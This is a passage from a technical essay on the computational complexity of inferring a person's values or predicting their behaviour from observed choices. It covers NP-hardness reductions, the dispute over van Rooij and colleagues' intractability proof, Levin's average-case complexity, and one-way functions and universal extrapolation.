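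The hard cases therefore combine arbitrary choices with an incomplete collection of menus. Incomplete collections are normal, since nobody watches a person choose from every possible menu. But in the reduction, what the customer picks from a menu depends on who quarrelled with whom, and no ordinary shopper has tastes like that. More orderly choices can also be hard to analyze. Many people narrow down a long list by one criterion, then by another, until one option remains. Demuynck proved that deciding whether a record fits someone who applies three or more criteria in this way is also NP-complete, though this is still a worst-case result.

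### Inferring goals with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule can weigh deviations differently, whereas counting mistakes or motives treats them all alike. Some cognitive scientists use the rule to model how people infer one another's goals. The problem is to find the most probable value function, given the prior probabilities, the planner and the record. The standard way to prove such problems hard is a reduction from satisfiability, and the canteen example can be used to construct a version of it.

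Suppose a separate coin toss decides whether the customer cares about each of a hundred things. The canteen sells a set meal of many courses, and the customer buys it only if every course appeals. Each course has its own three reasons to appeal, and any one is enough. The soup, for example, might appeal to anyone who cares about price, does not care about spice, or cares about animal welfare. The observer sees the customer buy the meal once. Each course corresponds to one clause of a logical formula, and the value functions that could have led to the purchase are exactly the assignments of true and false that satisfy the formula. If a fast method could find even one of them for every such meal, P would equal NP.

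Defenders of Bayesian models often reply that the mind only approximates these calculations, for example by sampling a few possibilities or settling for a satisfactory answer. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij answered in a 2011 letter, *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, that approximating is intractable too. In the set meal example, every value function with a probability above zero satisfies the formula, so even a method that settles for one a millionth as probable as the best has to solve the formula. Sampling value functions in proportion to their probability is no easier, because each sample would be a solution. If the customer also buys the set meal by accident 1% of the time when some course does not appeal, any guess is at least a hundredth as probable as the best, but guaranteeing a better ratio still requires solving the formula.

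Kwisthout and colleagues accept that brains may run algorithms of this kind, but they object that the word "approximation" does not explain how brains manage it. A modeller has to find restrictions on the input that make the task feasible and check that people's real circumstances meet them.

The canteen problem is hard because there are many possible things to care about, and the courses can combine them in arbitrary ways. Restricting either would fairly clearly help. With only ten things to care about, there are 1,024 candidates, and a program can check them all. If the things could be arranged in a line so that each course involved only near neighbours, a program could work along the line step by step. A shorter record would not help, since this one is already a single purchase.

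An approximation that is excellent by the usual standard can still fail the recovery task. Kwisthout (2015) notes that computer scientists usually require an approximate answer to score within some bound of the best answer. Here the score is probability, but two value functions with nearly equal probability can lead a helper to act differently. The observer who at first strongly favoured the gourmet ended up finding the two candidates almost equally probable, yet a helper would buy soup under one and steak under the other.

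Some real decisions resemble the set meal. Someone who buys a house accepts the price, the commute, the noise and much else at once, and an observer may struggle to say which of these mattered. But an observer usually sees a real person make other choices too, including refusals. When the set-meal customer turns down a single course, the observer learns three values at once, because none of the course's three reasons applies. The hard instances arise only when the customer has many independent concerns and the record never isolates a few of them. People guess each other's everyday goals within seconds, which suggests that everyday records are seldom like this.

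### Learning to behave like a person

The results so far concern explaining behaviour or recovering values. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to have proved that learning to act like a person from examples is also intractable. Their result might therefore apply even to a cashier who only wants to forecast tomorrow's lunch. They conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind.

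They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can use any learning method and draw perfect examples from a distribution D. Each example pairs a situation s with something a person did in it. For each situation, a set B_s of behaviours counts as human-like, out of a larger set B of possible behaviours. The engineer has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

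The fraction is the success rate of someone who picks behaviours at random. The margin ε(n) may shrink as the length n of a situation's description grows, but no faster than one over a fixed power of n. The engineer need not succeed every time, and the probability of success may shrink with n under the same kind of limit. The bar is meant to be very low, so that a proof of hardness would apply even more strongly to engineers with messy data and higher ambitions.

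The proof reduces another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance, to this one. The input is a supply of examples (x, y), where y is 0 or 1, and a promise that either some efficient program of at most k bits always gets y right from x, or no program of that length does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to tell which is true. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is intractable under standard assumptions. An engineer with a fast learning method could treat each x as a situation and each y as the only human-like response to it, run the method several times with K set to k, and test the resulting programs on fresh examples. If a perfect program exists, then with high probability at least one of the learned programs beats chance. If no program beats chance, none of the learned ones can. A fast learning method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance, so under the same assumptions no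 such method exists.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that van Rooij and colleagues use D in two different senses. In their description of the problem, D is the distribution of what people do, but in their reduction it is whatever distribution the Perfect-vs-Chance instance supplies, which can be any distribution that a polynomial-time process can generate. A method could learn human behaviour well and fail on those other distributions, so its existence would not produce the contradiction their proof needs.

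To show that the proof must go wrong somewhere, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also imply that no method can learn to label the photographs, which neural networks have done successfully since 2012, or even to sort images by whether they are brighter or darker than average grey. Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling a particular logical formula hard because satisfiability is NP-complete, when a fast method can solve the formula if its clauses have only two parts each.

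The objection succeeds. The theorem averages the program's success rate over situations, but the learning method has to cope with the worst possible distribution of situations and behaviours. For value inference, D is the distribution of people and environments that occur, and the theorem doesn't apply to it. The low bar in the definition also counts against the wider conclusion. If "I don't know" is a human-like reply in a tenth of all situations, and human-like replies make up less than a millionth of all possible strings of letters, a program that always prints "I don't know" beats chance by a wide margin. That bar is therefore trivial to clear on real human behaviour, however hard it is to clear on arbitrary distributions.

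Van Rooij and colleagues argue that their idealised conditions make the engineer's problem easier than the real one, so the real problem must be at least as hard. Guerzhoy replies that some of these conditions, such as error-free data, do make the problem easier, but that requiring the method to learn from distributions that have nothing to do with people may make it harder. Human behaviour has a lot of structure that a learning method can exploit. For instance, someone playing chess nearly always makes a legal move.

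Guerzhoy considers ways to repair the proof. One is to define human behaviour mathematically and reduce a hard problem to it, but nobody has such a definition. Another is to find some part of human behaviour that is hard to learn. For example, people can use pen and paper to carry out algorithms that scramble their input. In an extreme case, a person could encipher messages with a one-time pad, a secret random key as long as the message. No observer without the key could predict the output, but this reveals little about people in general, and Guerzhoy thinks a repair would have to show that the unlearnable part is interesting in its own right. Learning a scrambling algorithm may also become easy if the training data include the person's working or computer code for the same algorithm. A repaired proof would also have to allow for learning methods that happen to favour the kinds of pattern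 people produce, as some neural networks favour the patterns found in photographs.

*Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that carried the original proof, published Guerzhoy's objection in 2026. According to Guerzhoy's *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), the proof does establish that, under standard assumptions, a fast process can generate some distributions that no fast method can learn. Van Rooij and colleagues do not appear to have published a direct reply.

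The Perfect-vs-Chance result is the least connected of these to real people. Its examples are strings of bits that nobody has linked to anything people do, whereas the customer in the Houtman-Maks reduction at least has prices and purchases. Guerzhoy is careful, however, not to claim that human behaviour is easy to learn.

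## How hardness on average is defined and proved

Whether it is hard to infer real people's values depends on which records they produce and how often, so the definition of difficulty has to take frequency into account. The obvious definition, which is flawed, counts a method as fast on average if its expected running time is polynomial, where expected running time is the average over all inputs, weighted by their probability. *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (Impagliazzo, 1995) gives a short example of the flaw.

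Suppose a method takes n steps on inputs of length n, except on a fraction 1/2^n of them, where it takes 2^n steps. Its expected time is

n × (1 − 1/2^n) + 2^n × 1/2^n ≈ n + 1

which is polynomial. Now run the same method on a slower computer that needs T² steps wherever the first computer needed T. The expected time jumps to about n² + 2^n. For n = 50, that is a rise from 51 steps to about a million billion, although the slower computer still finishes in 2,500 steps on all but one input in a million billion. Bogdanov and Trevisan (2008), in *Average-Case Complexity*, argue that a sensible definition should give the same verdict on both computers.

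Median running time has a different flaw. A method that is fast on two-thirds of inputs and takes exponential time on the rest has a polynomial median, but hardly anyone would call it fast. Expected time can also make a method look worse than it is. Bogdanov and Trevisan recount the cryptographer Adi Shamir's 1979 point that a cipher is useless if an attacker can quickly break it for two keys out of three, even if the remaining keys make the expected time enormous.

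Levin, in *Average Case Complete Problems*, a two-page paper from 1986, repaired the definition. In its usual modern form, a method with running time T is polynomial on average if, for some ε above zero,

E[T^ε] = O(n)

where E is the expectation over inputs of length n, and O(n) means at most a constant times n. The slower computer passes this test with ε = 1/2, because taking the square root undoes the squaring and brings the expectation back to about n + 1. Any other polynomial slowdown only calls for a smaller ε. The method that takes 2^n steps on a third of inputs fails for every ε, since a third of 2^(εn) eventually outgrows any multiple of n.

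The formula limits how common slow inputs can be. The chance that the method needs more than t steps is at most a constant times n/t^ε. Suppose ε is 1/2, n is 100 and the constant is 1. Then at most one input in 10,000 takes more than a trillion steps, and finding one by random sampling would take at least 10,000 draws on average. Impagliazzo describes this as a contest in which whoever poses the problems gains at most a polynomial advantage over whoever solves them. The same bound applies to value inference, even though nobody there is trying to pose hard problems. If inference is easy on average, an observer would usually have to meet a great many people before meeting one whose values take very long to work out.

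### Distributions that a fast process can generate

A distributional problem is a computational problem together with a probability distribution over its inputs. Strictly, it needs a separate distribution for each input size, because polynomial time describes how running time grows as inputs get larger. This is slightly awkward for value inference because there is only one human population, so a theorist has to decide what longer records and richer menus would look like.

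The theory also has to restrict which distributions count. Without a restriction, average-case difficulty is the same as worst-case difficulty, as Bogdanov and Trevisan show with a theorem of Levin's and a later proof by Ming Li and Paul Vitányi. The proof uses a distribution in which each extra bit in an input's shortest description halves the input's probability. Suppose a fast method gives wrong answers with a total probability of at most 1/n³ on inputs of length n. If it gets any of these inputs wrong, the first one in alphabetical order can be described as "the first input of length n that this method gets wrong". The only part of that description that grows is the number n, which takes about log n bits to write, so the input has a probability of roughly 1/n. For large n this is far more than 1/n³, so there can be no such input, and the method is right every time. A table can cover the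 few short inputs that remain.

No fast process can generate that distribution, which suggests the usual restriction to samplable distributions, those that some polynomial-time random process generates. Bogdanov and Trevisan mention the argument that any distribution occurring in nature should be samplable, since some natural process must have produced it. That is plausible for people too, although the processes that shaped human values, including evolution, have had a very long time to run.

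A stricter requirement is that a fast program can compute how likely each input is. (Formally, it must compute the total probability of all inputs up to a given one in alphabetical order.) Distributions that meet this requirement are called computable. Records of behaviour may well be samplable without being computable. The canteen's set meal is an example, if coin tosses pick both the courses and the customer's concerns. A computer can generate these records quickly. But the probability of a purchase, given the menu, is the fraction of the 2^100 value functions under which every course appeals, and theorists believe that counting those functions is even harder than finding one.

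Impagliazzo uses DistNP to mean the class of NP problems paired with samplable distributions. De Haan (2026), in *Average-case complexity and Impagliazzo's Five Worlds*, calls that class sampNP and reserves DistNP for NP problems paired with computable distributions.

### Methods that may fail on a few inputs

An observer can't wait 2^n steps for an answer, so in practice they would stop the program at some limit and write "don't know". Levin's definition has an equivalent version based on errorless methods, which allow this answer. An errorless method takes an input and a tolerance δ, runs in time polynomial in n/δ, answers "don't know" with probability at most δ, and otherwise gives the right answer. Any method that is polynomial on average becomes errorless if the observer stops it at a suitable limit. Conversely, to get a method that is polynomial on average, the observer can run an errorless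 method with δ set to 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, until it produces an answer. The running time of each round grows polynomially in 1/δ, but the probability of needing another round is at most δ.

A heuristic method may instead give wrong answers, without warning, on a fraction δ of inputs. The difference between heuristic and errorless methods can be large. Suppose the set meal has 1,000 courses, and the canteen draws each course's three reasons to appeal at random from the hundred possible concerns. Under any one value function, a course appeals with probability 7/8, so all 1,000 appeal with probability about 10^−58. There are only about 10^30 value functions, so almost certainly none of them would lead a customer to buy the meal. A program that always prints "nobody would buy this" is therefore an excellent heuristic method. An errorless method would have to prove that no value function works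 for the particular meal it is given, and nobody knows a fast way to do that for most random meals with ten courses per possible concern.

A heuristic method for inferring values would get a few people's values wrong without flagging the errors, which matters if a helper then acts on those values. Impagliazzo did not know whether NP could be easy on average for heuristic methods but not for errorless ones, and recommended the question to other researchers.

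Hardness on average requires only that every fast method fails on a noticeable fraction of inputs, so a problem can qualify even if a fast method solves 99% of them. Andrew Yao showed how to turn mild hardness into severe hardness by bundling instances. Suppose that for 1% of yes-or-no questions, no fast method does better than a guess. A bundle of 500 questions contains at least one of these with probability above 99%. If the task is to say whether the number of yes answers in the bundle is odd, one such question is enough to make the final answer a guess. Bogdanov and Trevisan describe how Ryan O'Donnell adapted the idea to NP, using other ways to combine the answers. But the result is a new problem about bundles, so it does not make any one customer harder to understand.

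### Reductions that keep common inputs common

An ordinary reduction preserves answers but need not preserve probabilities. For instance, the reduction from dinner guests to shopping produces only very peculiar shopping records. Suppose a method handles all but one in a million real shopping records. The peculiar ones might make up less than a millionth of the total, so the method could fail on all of them, and then it would be no help with guest lists.

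Levin therefore added a condition, which theorists now call domination. Suppose f is a reduction from problem A, with distribution D, to problem B, with distribution D′. For every input y to problem B,

Σ D(x) ≤ p(n) × D′(y)

where the sum runs over every x that f turns into y, and p is some polynomial. In other words, the reduction may produce y more often than D′ does, but only by a polynomial factor. If the factor is 100 and a method for B fails on one input in a million, then the same method, applied after the reduction, fails on at most one input to A in 10,000. An easy B therefore means an easy A, and a hard A means a hard B.

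Most reductions in the NP-completeness literature don't show that the target problem is hard on average. Levin and Venkatesan, in *An Average Case NP-complete Graph Coloring Problem*, explain that these reductions rely on gadgets, special structures that occur in only a negligible fraction of the target problem's inputs. The problem may be easy on all other inputs.

### A complete problem

A distributional problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class reduces to it in this stricter sense. The simplest example is bounded halting. Its input consists of a checking program M, a string x, and a time limit t, written as a row of t ones so that the input's length is at least t. The question is whether M, given x, accepts some proposed solution within t steps. Every NP problem is a special case. For the explanation task, x would be the record of behaviour,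 and M would check whether a proposed account is short enough and reproduces the behaviour.

Bounded halting is thus NP-complete almost by definition, but the stricter reduction takes more work. If coin tosses generate both M and x, then M is a particular ℓ-bit checker with probability about 1/2^ℓ. This probability may be tiny, but it doesn't change as x gets longer, so it introduces only a constant factor, which domination allows.

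The main difficulty is x, because records of behaviour are not distributed like coin tosses. Suppose the thrifty canteen customer buys 100 lunches, which take 200 bits to record plainly. The customer buys soup all 100 times with probability 1/2^100, but coin tosses produce the plain record of 100 soups with probability 1/2^200. The reduction would therefore produce that record 2^100 times too often.

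The solution is to compress the record first. Soup is coded as 0, noodles as 10, curry as 110 and steak as 111. The record of 100 soups is now 100 bits long, so coin tosses produce it with probability 1/2^100, which is also the probability that the customer orders 100 soups. The two probabilities match for every other record too, because the length of each meal's code matches its probability (one bit for 1/2, two for 1/4, three for 1/8). The reduction outputs the compressed record and a new checker that decompresses it and then runs the old checker.

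For any computable distribution, a program can build such a code by placing the inputs side by side on a line from 0 to 1. Each input gets a stretch as long as its probability, and its code is just enough binary digits to identify that stretch. Every NP problem with a computable distribution therefore reduces to bounded halting on coin-toss inputs. If a fast method solved bounded halting on nearly all of those inputs, every such problem would have a fast method that works on nearly all of its own inputs.

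The constant factor can be extremely small. If the checker for the explanation task is 1,000 bits long, a random input contains it with probability 1/2^1000, so nobody will ever draw such an input. A method could fail on every one of these inputs and still look perfect in any test that anyone could run. Completeness describes how difficulty grows, and it does not imply that a typical random input is hard. Levin and Venkatesan point out that complete problems must have many easy instances, because easy problems reduce to them too.

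Levin's own complete problem was about tiling. Each tile is a square with a letter at every corner, and two tiles can be neighbours only if the letters on their shared side match. The input is a list of permitted tiles and a random string of matching ones, and the task is to extend the string to a full square. In the proof, each row of the square represents a computer's memory one step after the row before, so filling in the square amounts to finding a solution that a checking program accepts.

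Levin and Venkatesan later proved completeness for a colouring problem on random networks. They could not simply insert gadgets, so they built the reduction from structures that random networks usually contain. Even so, the colouring rules are themselves random, drawn from nearly two million possible patterns on three points. Bogdanov and Trevisan call applying the theory to natural problems with natural distributions an outstanding open question. However, *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland* (Nanashima and Hirahara, 2026) has since linked the average hardness of NP to a problem about learning short programs from data.

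The explanation task requires an account, whereas bounded halting requires only a yes or a no. In the worst case this makes little difference, because a program can find a solution by repeatedly asking whether there is one before a given point in alphabetical order. On average, that strategy can fail because its last few questions all concern points very close to the solution. Such questions are so rare among random ones that a method that is good on average might get all of them wrong. Bogdanov and Trevisan present a method by Shai Ben-David and colleagues that avoids this problem. If there is only one solution, a program can determine each of its bits with a separate yes-or-no question. If there are several, adding random conditions will often eliminate all but one. So if every yes-or-no problem in NP is easy on average for uniformly random inputs, finding the solutions is easy on average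 too.

### Why samplable distributions are no harder than uniform ones

The compression code works only if a program can compute probabilities, which may be infeasible for records of behaviour. This left open the possibility that every NP problem is easy on average under simple distributions but some are hard under samplable ones. Impagliazzo and Levin (1990) ruled this out in *No Better Ways to Generate Hard NP Instances*. They proved that if every NP problem is easy on average for uniformly random inputs, then every NP problem is easy on average under every samplable distribution, provided the algorithms can be randomized.

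The proof starts from the process S that generates the inputs by turning a string of uniformly random coin tosses r into an input x. We can ask whether S(r) has a solution, given r instead of x. If this question is hard, we already have a hard problem with uniform inputs. If it is easy even though the original was hard, r must contain useful information that x does not, so recovering r from x must be hard. Recovering r is also an NP problem, because anyone can check a proposed r by running S. But its inputs are still not uniform, and most of the work in the proof is making them uniform.

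In Bogdanov and Trevisan's version, the reduction replaces x with a random label. If S produces x with probability about 1/2^k, the label is k + 7 bits long, so uniform coin tosses produce it with the same probability, to within a constant factor. The new problem is to find coin tosses that make S produce an input with that label, together with a solution for that input. A different input may have the same label, because although few inputs are as common as x, there may be very many rarer ones. The reduction therefore adds a random test that most strings of coin tosses fail. Many strings lead to x, and on average at least eight of them pass. The chance that at least one string leading to another input both passes and matches the label is at most 1/8.

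The reduction is not given k, so it has to guess. It guesses correctly often enough that a few repetitions for each possible value of k are enough, and wrong guesses do no harm because solutions are easy to check.

If people are samplable, the theorem implies that a fast method for nearly all random bounded halting inputs would yield a fast method for the explanation task on nearly all people, whatever people are like. The second method might depend on the process that generates people. But if bounded halting is hard on average, explanation is hard for some populations, though not necessarily for ours.

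### Moving a hard distribution to the explanation task

All of this is conditional, because nobody has proved that any NP problem is hard on average, even assuming that P ≠ NP. Bogdanov and Trevisan proved that one common style of argument cannot derive average-case hardness from P ≠ NP unless another widely held conjecture is false. Such an argument gives a program that solves worst-case inputs by running a method that works only on average on a list of inputs, all fixed in advance. *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity* (2026) treats the link between worst-case and average-case hardness as still unproved even for the polynomial hierarchy, a class that contains NP. Most theorists still believe that some NP problems are hard on average, partly because cryptography would be impossible otherwise.

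Suppose they are right, and that problem A is hard on average under a samplable distribution D. Let f be any ordinary reduction from A to another problem B, including one that uses gadgets. Then B is hard on average under the distribution produced by drawing x from D and outputting f(x). If a fast method solved B for nearly all inputs from this distribution, we could solve A by drawing x from D, computing f(x) and running the method, and we would fail exactly as often as the method does. A would then be easy on average, which contradicts the assumption. Domination holds automatically here because the target distribution is defined as the output of f.

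This applies to the Houtman-Maks index, the size of the largest consistent set of purchases in a shopping record. We can translate the inputs of any NP problem that is hard on average into logical formulas, then into lists of quarrelling dinner guests, and then into prices and purchases. Each step is fast, so the resulting population of shoppers is samplable, and no fast method can compute the index for nearly all of them. Nobody seems to have published this application, but it is an instance of a general remark by Bogdanov and Trevisan that if any problem in NP is hard on average, every NP-hard problem is hard under some samplable distribution, "albeit a very unnatural one".

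The shoppers in this population are unnatural, since they buy one dish a day at prices that encode an unrelated computation. Levin and Venkatesan also caution that the distribution a reduction produces may not be one that anybody cares about. So showing that inference is hard for some population of possible people adds little to showing that it is NP-hard. The two sides disagree about which distribution real people follow.

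Because of the domination condition, a proof about real people would have to show that the records the reduction produces also occur among real people, at most polynomially less often than the reduction produces them. Nobody has shown this for the reductions from guest lists or formulas to customers. The hard cases could be a small minority, though. If one real shopper in a hundred came from the hard distribution, inferring shoppers' values would count as hard on average, even if a fast method worked perfectly for the other ninety-nine.

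Proving that the recovery task is hard on average takes more than transferring a hard distribution to it, because the record has to come from someone who has values. A reduction can turn any formula into a set meal, but the record can show a purchase only if there is a customer who likes every course. If the formulas are hard to solve, the process that writes the menus cannot find such a customer any more easily than the observer can. It has to start from the customer's values and build the menu around them, without making those values easy to infer from the purchase. Impagliazzo and Levin draw a similar distinction between setting problems that are hard for other people and setting problems that are also hard for oneself. Recovering values is a problem of the first kind, since the process that generates a person's behaviour starts from that person's values.

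## One-way functions and inference from behaviour to hidden causes

To recover a person's values, an observer has to work backwards through the process that generates the person's behaviour. Some calculations seem much harder to do backwards than forwards. Multiplying 6,547 by 7,079 takes a few minutes with pen and paper, but someone who sees only the answer, 46,346,213, may have to try hundreds of possible divisors to find the two primes. Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Identify ‘Master Problem’ Underlying All Cryptography* uses this example to explain one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to invert on typical outputs.

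Multiplication could also hide a person's values. Suppose every spice in a vast catalogue has its own large prime number, and a customer multiplies the numbers of two favourite spices and writes the product on every order form. Anyone who has seen one form can predict the next, and the product determines both spices. But a helper who wants to buy the spices has to factor the product, and nobody has published a fast way to do that on an ordinary computer when the primes are hundreds of digits long.

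Formally, let f be a function that a program can compute in polynomial time, and let r be a string of n random bits. f is one-way if, for every fast randomized method A and every polynomial p,

Pr[f(A(f(r))) = f(r)] < 1/p(n)

for all sufficiently large n. A doesn't have to find r itself, because any input with the same output counts. (Several of the theorems below use a variant in which the bound has to hold only for infinitely many n.)

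Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would also show that P ≠ NP, because a proposed input is easy to check by computing f. The reverse does not follow, because NP problems might be hard only in the worst case. This distinction may soon matter more. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who wrote in November 2026 that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far".

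Breaking one candidate function would not settle the question either, because other candidates could survive even if multiplication turned out to be easy to invert. Levin did construct a function in 1985 that is one-way if any function is, but it is very artificial. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), US security agencies announced on 2 December 2026 that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect some cryptographic systems in use but pose no immediate and widespread threat.

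Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass later tied the question to a more natural problem. They proved that one-way functions exist exactly when no fast method can estimate, for nearly all strings, the length of the shortest program that prints the string within a time limit. Estimating this length is close to the explanation task, except that the program need not consist of values and a planner. But the strings are random, not records of anyone's behaviour.

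### Working backwards from a record to its seeds

A program can simulate one customer's choices at three canteen lunches with ten coin tosses. The first toss decides whether the customer is thrifty or a gourmet. Each lunch then uses three tosses, which have eight possible outcomes. For a thrifty customer, four of these mean soup, two mean noodles, one means curry and one means steak. For a gourmet, one means soup, one means noodles, two mean curry and four mean steak.

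The full string of tosses is called the seed. Of the 1,024 possible seeds, 18 produce the record of soup, curry and soup, and 16 of those 18 belong to a thrifty customer. A seed drawn at random from those 18 therefore belongs to a thrifty customer with probability 8/9, the same answer Bayes' rule gave. An observer who can draw random seeds that fit the record doesn't need to go through every candidate value function.

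Inverting a function is a weaker ability, because it only requires finding some seed that fits. A method for inverting might return the same one of the two gourmet seeds every time. But Russell Impagliazzo and Michael Luby proved in 1989 that the weaker ability is enough. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) explains that if fast methods can find some seed for the typical outputs of every fast function, they can also choose nearly uniformly at random among the seeds that fit.

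In the proof, the observer adds random conditions on the seed, such as "tosses 2, 3 and 7 include an odd number of heads". Each seed meets any one condition with probability 1/2, so it meets eight of them with probability 1/256. Usually none of the 18 seeds meets all eight, and the observer tries again with new conditions. In about one attempt in fifteen, at least one seed meets them all, and in about 97% of those cases only one does, so the inverting method has to return it. Each seed was equally likely to be the one returned, so the result is close to a random draw. The observer doesn't know beforehand that there are 18 seeds, but can start with many conditions and remove them until the inverting method begins to succeed.

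The converse follows directly, because anyone who could draw random seeds for every fast process could invert every fast function. *Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions* (2026) states that seed sampling is possible if and only if one-way functions do not exist. *How Not to Build Microcrypt* (2026), a paper on quantum cryptography, uses a version for processes that output a pair of strings, where the task is to sample the second string after seeing the first. For value inference, the first string is the record and the second is the value function.

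If one-way functions do not exist and the observer has the program for D, the process that generates people and situations, the recovery task is feasible as far as the record allows. The observer draws 1,000 seeds, reads the value function from each, and picks the act with the best average value. In the canteen, about 889 of the seeds are thrifty. Soup has an average value of about 1.78 and steak about 0.22, so a helper buys soup. The same procedure works for a customer with a hundred possible concerns if the record is typical of D. On rare records it may fail without warning, because running the process again confirms that a seed produces the record, but not that it is representative of the seeds that do.

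Having the program for D is a very strong assumption, though. The program specifies how common each kind of person is and which of its variables are the person's values. So it already contains the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be necessary, and seed sampling cannot supply them.

### Predicting a person without knowing the process

Nobody has a program for D, but prediction might still be feasible. Impagliazzo and Levin suggested in 1990 that if one-way functions do not exist, a single method could predict the output of every fast process. They called it universal extrapolation but gave no details. Hirahara and Nanashima (2023), in *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference*, supplied them. (Pessiland is Impagliazzo's name for a world in which NP is hard on average but one-way functions do not exist.)

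Their learning theorem uses a setting that Moni Naor and Guy Rothblum introduced in 2006. In it, Alice and Bob share a secret and exchange messages. Eve sees only the messages, and wants to imitate Bob so well that Alice can't tell the difference. More generally, a fast process generates a hidden state of s bits. At each step, another fast process uses the state to produce an observation, and may also change the state. For a person, the state could include values, habits and memories, and it could change over time, for example as a customer gets tired of soup.

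The learner has to predict the next observation. Its prediction counts as good if the statistical distance from the true odds is at most ε, where the true odds are those that someone who knew the initial state and the whole past would give. Hirahara and Nanashima prove that if one-way functions do not exist, one fast learner can make a good prediction with probability at least 1 − δ for every process of this kind, after a number of observations proportional to

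s / (ε²δ)

If one-way functions exist, no fast learner can do this. The theorem is about predicting at a randomly chosen point in the record, so a successful learner is right on most days but not necessarily on any particular day. In a more general version, the learner sees each day's menu before predicting the choice.

The canteen is enough to show why the number of observations has this form. Suppose the cashier doesn't know whether the customer is thrifty or a gourmet, and gives each record the average of its two probabilities. If the customer is thrifty, this blend gives every record at least half its true probability. Therefore

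log₂(true probability of the record ÷ blended probability) ≤ 1

no matter how many lunches there are. The probability of a record is the product of the probabilities of the individual lunches, each given the earlier ones, so the logarithm is a sum with one term per lunch. On average, each term measures how far the cashier's odds for that lunch are from the true ones, and this average is never negative.

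The cashier's errors over 1,000 lunches thus add up to at most one bit, an average of at most 0.001 bits per lunch. The error can exceed 0.01 bits on no more than a tenth of the lunches. By Pinsker's inequality, an error of 0.01 bits means a statistical distance of at most 0.06.

A person with an s-bit state is one of 2^s candidates, so the blend gives each record at least 1/2^s of its true probability, and the errors add up to at most s bits. Over s/(ε²δ) lunches, the average error is therefore at most ε²δ. This means that at most a fraction δ of the errors exceed ε², and the rest correspond to a statistical distance below ε.

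If the candidates are unknown, the observer can blend all programs. Let Q_t be the distribution of outputs from writing a program by coin tosses and running it for t steps. If some d-bit program simulates the person, the coin tosses produce it with probability about 1/2^d. Q_t therefore gives each record at least roughly 1/2^d of its true probability, and the rest of the argument still holds.

Checking every program would take far too long. But Q_t is a known, fast process, so the observer can use seed sampling to draw a random program that prints the lunches so far, and see what it prints next. This step fails if one-way functions exist. *Learning with Simulators* (2026) notes that the 2023 proof depends crucially on their absence at this step.

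Suppose 1,000 bits are enough to describe a person, and we want the learner to come within 0.1 of the true odds nine times out of ten. Ignoring constants, the theorem requires 1,000/(0.01 × 0.1), or a million observations. Collecting one per waking minute would take about three years. If the description takes a million bits, the learner needs a billion observations, which would take nearly 3,000 years. The constants could make these figures much larger, partly because the description must also cover the process that turns the state into behaviour.

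For some people, the formula gives far more observations than needed. One bit separates the thrifty customer from the gourmet, so the formula gives 1,000 lunches, although twenty typical ones are enough to tell them apart. But no method could do much better for every possible person. *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2025) shows that even a learner with unlimited time needs a number of observations proportional to s/ε² + s/δ, which is 110,000 for the person with a 1,000-bit description. Naor and Rothblum's earlier bound was s/(ε⁴δ²), or a billion observations for the same person, and their learner had to know the process.

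Universal extrapolation draws one possible next act at random, which is not always the best guess. For the thrifty customer, a random draw with the right odds matches the actual lunch only 34% of the time, while a cashier who always guesses soup is right half the time. To find the most likely meal, or to estimate the odds of each, the observer can repeat the extrapolation many times and count the results. Hirahara and Nanashima generalise this to any prediction problem that would be easy for someone who could sample from the true odds of the next act. A fast learner can solve such a problem from past data, though it may need more of it.

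None of this recovers the customer's values. The learner outputs only acts, and the programs it samples don't need to have any part that corresponds to values. A helper who looked inside a sampled program for something to maximise could find thrifty values or perverse ones. Observing more lunches would not help the helper choose between them.

Finding a short explanation may also remain hard. Nanashima and Hirahara study how hard it is to estimate the length of the shortest program that gives the correct yes-or-no answer in most situations. Their result depends on ℓ, roughly the number of bits of hint, beyond coin tosses, that a program with unlimited time needs to generate the examples. If one-way functions do not exist, a fast method can estimate the shortest length to within a factor proportional to ℓ on typical inputs. But if NP is hard on average, no fast method can reliably estimate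 it to within a slightly smaller factor, ℓ^(1−o(1)), on some samplable distributions. If both conditions hold, an observer could predict people well and still be unable to find explanations close to the shortest.

### Computational depth

The learner takes longer for some people than for others, depending on the computational depth of their initial state. Computational depth is how much longer an object's description must be if it has to be generated quickly rather than in unlimited time. For an object x and a time limit t,

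depth(x) = log₂(1/Q_t(x)) − K(x)

where K(x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of x, the length of the shortest program that prints it with no time limit. The other term is roughly the length of the shortest fast description.

A deep object has a short description that takes a very long time to unpack. One plausible example is a list of the results of a million chess positions under perfect play. A short program could produce the list by searching every possible continuation, but as far as anyone knows, a fast program would need to contain most of the answers. A list of 1,000 coin tosses is shallow, because there is almost certainly no description much shorter than the list, even with unlimited time to unpack it. A row of 1,000 nines is also shallow, because a short program can print it quickly.

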